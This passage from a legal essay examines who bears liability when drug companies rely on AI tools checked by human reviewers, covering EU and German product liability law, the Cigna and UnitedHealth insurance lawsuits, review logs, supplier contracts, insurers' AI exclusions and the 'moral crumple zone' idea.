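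An EU directive binds member states but does not by itself give patients rights against companies. If Austria misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a patient in Vienna may therefore have to rely on existing Austrian law for a time, although the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. She could find it harder to obtain the company's evidence than a patient in a country that met the deadline.

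Germany will apply its new product liability law to software but not to most injuries from medicines. The directive preserves rights under special liability systems that already existed in national law on 30 July 1985, and Germany has one for drugs. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), excludes cases where an authorised medicine for human use, supplied to a consumer in Germany, kills or injures someone. The German Medicines Act governs those claims. The German insurers' association GDV describes the Act's liability rules as especially strict and notes that they require companies to have funds or insurance to cover claims.

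The Medicines Act makes a company liable without fault if the medicine, used as intended, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable, or if the injury resulted from labelling or product information that did not reflect the state of medical knowledge. The second ground fits the late warning, and the reviewer's care would be no defence. The company could still dispute whether unanalysed letters in its files were part of medical knowledge at the time. The patient would argue that a company cannot keep a risk out of medical knowledge by miscoding reports of it.

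German patients also have a right to information from the manufacturer. In February, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was still considering the extent of that right in a case against a vaccine maker (Fiedler, 2026, *Arzneimittelhaftung*). Its decision could affect how much patients can learn about how a company handled earlier reports.

Read literally, the exclusion in the Bundesregierung's bill may also prevent a German patient from suing the vendor of the coding tool under the new law, because her injury would still result from taking a medicine. She could instead sue the vendor or the drug company for negligence, since both the bill and the directive preserve fault-based claims. The quality of the review would then matter much as it does in a US negligence case.

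### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have set separate rules for fault-based claims. It would have helped people injured by AI to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to establish a causal link between someone's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs negligence claims involving AI, except where specific EU rules apply.

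The withdrawal makes little difference to the woman in the example. The proposal took its definition of high-risk systems from the AI Act, and tools that code side-effect reports usually fall outside that definition. According to its preamble, the proposal also did not need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice. A drug company could have argued that its reviewer made the decision and that the AI only suggested a code. Adding a reviewer might therefore have weakened the patient's position, even if the reviewer checked almost nothing. Companies cannot escape liability this way under Directive 2024/2853, because liability under it does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake.

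### What review is worth under each route

The table applies each route to the late liver warning. Human review is not a complete defence under any of them, but evidence of careful review can defeat a claim that depends on fault.

| Route | Role of human review | The late-warning example |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing defect | Irrelevant once the patient has proved the defect and causation | No claim, because the tablets matched their design |
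| US failure to warn, most states | Useful evidence of what the company should have known, but not a defence | A good claim against a brand-name company, though federal law would normally block it against a generic one |
| US failure to warn, California | Irrelevant to strict liability if the risk was known or knowable | A strong claim, because the letters revealed the hospital stays |
| US negligence | Useful evidence, which can defeat the claim if the company and its reviewer took reasonable care | A strong claim if the company overloaded its reviewer and never measured her catch rate |
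| Directive 2024/2853, against the drug company | Irrelevant to liability | A good claim if the missing warning made the tablets defective |
| Directive 2024/2853, against the AI vendor | Does not reduce the vendor's liability; foreseeable lapses in review may help to show a defect | Possible but difficult, because causation is indirect |
| German Medicines Act | Irrelevant to liability | A good claim if the label did not reflect medical knowledge |
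| Fault-based claims under EU countries' national laws | Useful evidence, which can defeat the claim | Depends on the reviewer's workload, training and access to the letters |

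## What review records show, and who bears the loss

Evidence of careful review can defeat a negligence claim, so lawyers on both sides will want the review records. FDA's rules on electronic records call for secure, time-stamped audit trails of what users create, change or delete. An AI tool used in GMP work therefore usually leaves a log of who approved each output and when. The company keeps the log for inspectors, but a patient's lawyers, a prosecutor or the tool's supplier may also rely on it.

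### What a log can prove

Suppose a reviewer opens an AI-rated deviation at 9.02 and the original incident report a minute later. At 9.14 she changes the rating from low to high and notes that staff had not cleared another product's labels from the line. That entry is good evidence that she really checked the rating. A few hundred such entries would also make her approvals more believable.

Approvals alone prove much less, and they can count against the company when read alongside its other documents. If the validation report gives the tool an error rate of 2%, about 200 of 10,000 ratings should be wrong. If the log contains 10,000 approvals and no changes, either the tool did far better in use than in testing or, as a patient's lawyers would argue, the reviewers missed every error.

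Timestamps can also mislead. A reviewer who reads 30 reports over two hours and approves them together at the end leaves 30 approvals a second or two apart. Unless the system also records when she opened each report, the company can't distinguish her from someone who clicked through without reading. Recording this takes little effort, but it also makes careless review easier to prove.

Keeping fewer records also carries legal risk. GMP rules set minimum retention periods, and US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

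No published decision appears to have evaluated a drug company's log of human review of AI outputs. The closest litigation involves US health insurers that had doctors sign off on refusals to pay.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system compared the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match under Cigna's coverage policies, the claim went to one of its medical directors, who could approve a refusal. ProPublica published an investigation of the system in March 2023. That July, a group of patients sued in California, alleging that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported a further allegation that one medical director had rejected 60,000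 claims in a month. At the same average speed, that would have taken her about 20 hours.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarises each side's case, the patients allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", so the case is better evidence about rapid sign-off than about AI.

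The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected the reading that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plan's plain language, even assuming Cigna had discretion to interpret the plan. He had to accept the patients' factual allegations as true at that stage, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button.

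Cigna's records also helped it. A medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx refusal produced a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters for three of the six patients. Those three had no contrary evidence, so the judge dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. A fourth patient lost two claims because he had sued too late, and one of his letters, from 2016, had mentioned PxDx. A drug company could similarly benefit if its log showed that the AI had never handled the disputed report or batch.

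Two kinds of claim survived, one for breach of the duties Cigna owes as administrator of employees' health plans and one under California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027 and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have ruled on the class.

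### UnitedHealth and the records of oversight

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that its subsidiary naviHealth used for older patients in nursing facilities. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The patients allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

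The lawsuit is also the source of a widely quoted "90% error rate". Potter explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence of how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Drug companies should be equally careful with their own figures, because the errors found when someone disputes an AI rating are not a random sample of all errors.

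No court has decided whether UnitedHealth's doctors made the decisions, but a ruling on evidence is already useful to drug companies. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from March, the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to supplant doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce:

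- policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using the tool
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who made care recommendations
- documents in which its internal AI Review Board discussed the tool, and the names of the board's members
- projected savings on this kind of care from its purchase of naviHealth

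The judge refused to order disclosure of the source code, the underlying data or internal investigations of other algorithms. She was therefore more interested in how people used and supervised the tool than in how it worked.

The pay and disciplinary records matter because staff were allegedly under pressure to follow the predictions. Potter relays a report by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is true, staff could have had good reason to follow a prediction even when they saw it was wrong. A log of their approvals would reveal this only if read alongside the target.

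The same kind of order against a drug company could cover reviewers' daily quotas, their bonuses and the minutes of its AI committee. Older records would allow a comparison with the period before the company adopted the tool. If a site rated 10% of its deviations as high-risk before it had a classifier and 3% afterwards, the company would need a good explanation for the drop.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the patients' request to sue as a class and called for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because at a September hearing the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the patients' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides for a joint proposal on further extensions.

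### How an insurer's duties differ

Both insurers are in court because of promises to their customers. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and federal law blocked several of the patients' other legal claims. *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026), likewise traces the court's decision on evidence to the allegation that the insurer had not kept its contractual promises. In Cigna's case, the patients also rely on a California statute that reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed doctors.

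A drug company normally makes no such promise to patients, so a patient usually can't sue just because nobody reviewed an AI output. An insurer's refusal also directly affects one identifiable customer, whereas a wrong deviation rating may affect thousands of patients or none.

The argument that reviewers only push a button matters more when a drug company has promised human review, for example in a written procedure, a reply to an FDA inspection or a quality agreement with a business partner. If the document says that a qualified person "assesses" each rating, a court or regulator could reasonably decide that clicking "approve" is not an assessment. A company that intends to check only a sample should say so in the document.

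### What a supplier contract can shift

A company that has to pay for an AI error may try to recover the money from the tool's supplier, but standard terms for business AI services give it little basis for doing so. These terms typically state that outputs may be wrong, disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and make the customer responsible for checking outputs before relying on them. Some specifically mention human review.

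Under these terms, the review log can become evidence in a commercial dispute. If a drug company sued its supplier over a wrong side-effect code, the supplier would ask whether the company had checked the code as the contract required. A log showing approval after five seconds would help the supplier argue that it had not. Careful review would help the company, but the company would then have to make the awkward argument that the error was too hard for even careful reviewers to find.

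An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. AI suppliers often indemnify customers against claims that their tool infringes copyright or patents, but are much less willing to cover injuries caused by wrong outputs. Contracts also commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits. If a tool costs $300,000 a year and an error leads to $40 million in settlements and recall costs, the supplier would pay less than 1% of the loss under such a cap. Some indemnities require the customer to cover claims against the supplier that arise from the customer's use of the outputs. If a patient sued the supplier directly, the drug company might then have to pay.

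A large drug company can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap on the supplier's liability for patient injuries, notice before the model changes, and data on errors that other customers have found. The notice and the error data may be worth more than the higher cap because they help the company prevent injuries. An indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay, and a small software firm could go bankrupt long before paying $40 million.

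A contract between a company and its supplier can decide which of them finally pays a patient, but it can't reduce what she is entitled to claim, because she is not a party to it. It also can't make a drug lawful if a regulator considers it adulterated, or transfer a prison sentence from the company's manager to the supplier's. Criminal fines may be hard to shift too, since many legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to pay someone else's fine.

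### Contractors that use AI

Drug companies also buy services from contractors who use AI, sometimes without saying so. The company responsible for a clinical trial, known as the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to run it. Under ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on clinical trials, the sponsor may transfer activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, and should oversee important work that the contractor passes on to someone else. EU guidance on side-effect monitoring similarly leaves final responsibility with the company that holds the marketing authorisation.

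US trial rules go further by letting a sponsor transfer its regulatory obligations to a contract research organisation in writing. FDA can then act against the contractor for failing to meet them. Any obligation the document doesn't describe stays with the sponsor. If an agreement transfers "safety reporting" without mentioning the review of AI-coded reports, the parties may dispute who was responsible for that review.

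A sponsor therefore needs to know which of its contractors' tasks involve AI. The contract should require the contractor to disclose any AI tool before using it, report changes to the model, and supply its review logs and test results on request. Without these terms, the sponsor could remain responsible for the contractor's review but have no right to know what share of errors the review catches.

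### Insurers' AI exclusions

Companies usually insure against losses they can't pass to a supplier. Until recently, many liability policies did not mention AI, and a loss involving AI could be covered because nothing excluded it. The law firm Fenwick compares this to the early years of "silent cyber" cover, before insurers began to exclude cyberattacks from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them.

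The change began in January 2026, when Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | Part of the policy | What it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
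| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08 is the most worrying for a drug company, because it removes cover for the kind of loss a patient would claim for. CG 40 48 would leave that cover in place. Jones Day (2026) notes that insurers don't have to use any of them, and in July Verisk did not yet know how many had used them. Many drug companies also buy specialised product liability policies that don't follow ISO's wording, so each company has to read its own.

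The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language model that drafts specifications or codes side-effect reports clearly fits this definition. A camera system that accepts or rejects tablets is a doubtful case because it creates no content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could call its output a "response".

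If a person reviewed the AI's output, the company could argue that the exclusion does not apply because the patient's injury arose out of the reviewer's mistake or the drug itself, and only remotely out of the AI. The insurer would reply that "arising out of" requires only some causal connection. US courts often read that phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the customer's favour. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, said there was not yet a leading case on how courts will read the AI exclusions. A company that counts on its reviewer to preserve its cover is therefore taking a considerable risk.

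Managers may also have a gap in their insurance. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors and officers policies. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to the customer's own policies and procedures on AI and to any breach of duty in using AI. It could apply to a claim that a director had allowed human review to become a formality. Other directors and officers policies may still pay, and Jones Day expects that some will cover investigations or shareholder claims over a company's exaggerated statements about its AI.

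McMullin expects insurers to adopt some version of these exclusions quickly, but she thinks some will prefer to charge a higher premium for the risk. Verisk lists drug discovery among the uses of generative AI that could lead to claims over defective products. A drug company that wants to keep its cover should raise the matter before renewal. An underwriter would presumably be more interested in measured catch rates than in an assurance that a person signs everything, though no insurer appears to have published terms that depend on catch rates.

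### The moral crumple zone

Contracts and insurance don't settle who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

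One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them. A reviewer who sees only an AI's coded fields is in a similar position, because the screen shows the tool's conclusions rather than what happened to the patient.

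A hypothetical quality reviewer receives 80 AI-rated deviations a day and has four hours to check them, or three minutes each. At the 12 minutes assumed earlier for a proper check, she could do only 20. She can reject a rating but can't stop the tool or refuse work. She approves one "low" rating after 40 seconds, and the deviation turns out to be a label mix-up that has reached patients.

Elish's idea predicts part of what happens next. The log contains the reviewer's name, the time and the 40 seconds, but the decision to give her 80 ratings a day may not be recorded anywhere. The easiest finding for the company's investigation is human error, and the easiest remedy is to retrain her. The supplier would also blame her, since the contract made the customer responsible for checking.

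The idea is a poor guide to who bears the loss in law, since the patient would normally sue the company and the US rule on corporate officers is aimed at managers. Under the EU's GMP guide, a company that identifies human error as a cause should justify this and take care not to overlook faults in the process or system. The reviewer is therefore unlikely to pay the compensation, but she could still lose her job or her professional reputation, a danger the idea describes well.

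### When named responsibility is fair

A good reason to keep names on approvals is that people tend to take more care over a decision they will have to answer for, as the experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggested. If nobody were responsible for a rating, each person could assume that someone else had checked it. The EU's Qualified Person exists for much the same reason.

But the prospect of blame can improve a review only if the reviewer can do something differently. Fear of blame won't give her 12 minutes for a review if she has only three. It might even make the record worse if she protects herself by typing the same careful-sounding reason into every entry.

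A fair arrangement for the reviewer in the example would limit her to about 20 ratings in her four hours, or give her enough colleagues to share the other 60. She would see the original incident reports and know which sites the tool had never been tested on. She could leave a rating undecided at the end of the day without penalty, and could suspend the tool at her site until someone outside production had looked into her concern. The manager who sets the workload should sign for it, so that an investigator can find the manager's name as well as hers.

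Planted errors can be used to judge a reviewer's individual mistake. If reviewers with the same queue catch only 20% of errors like the one she missed, four out of five of her colleagues would have missed it too, and disciplining her would not protect the next patient. If they catch 95%, her approval needs explaining. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a rating if she had 12 minutes, the original report and the power to stop the tool, but approved the rating after 40 seconds without opening the report.
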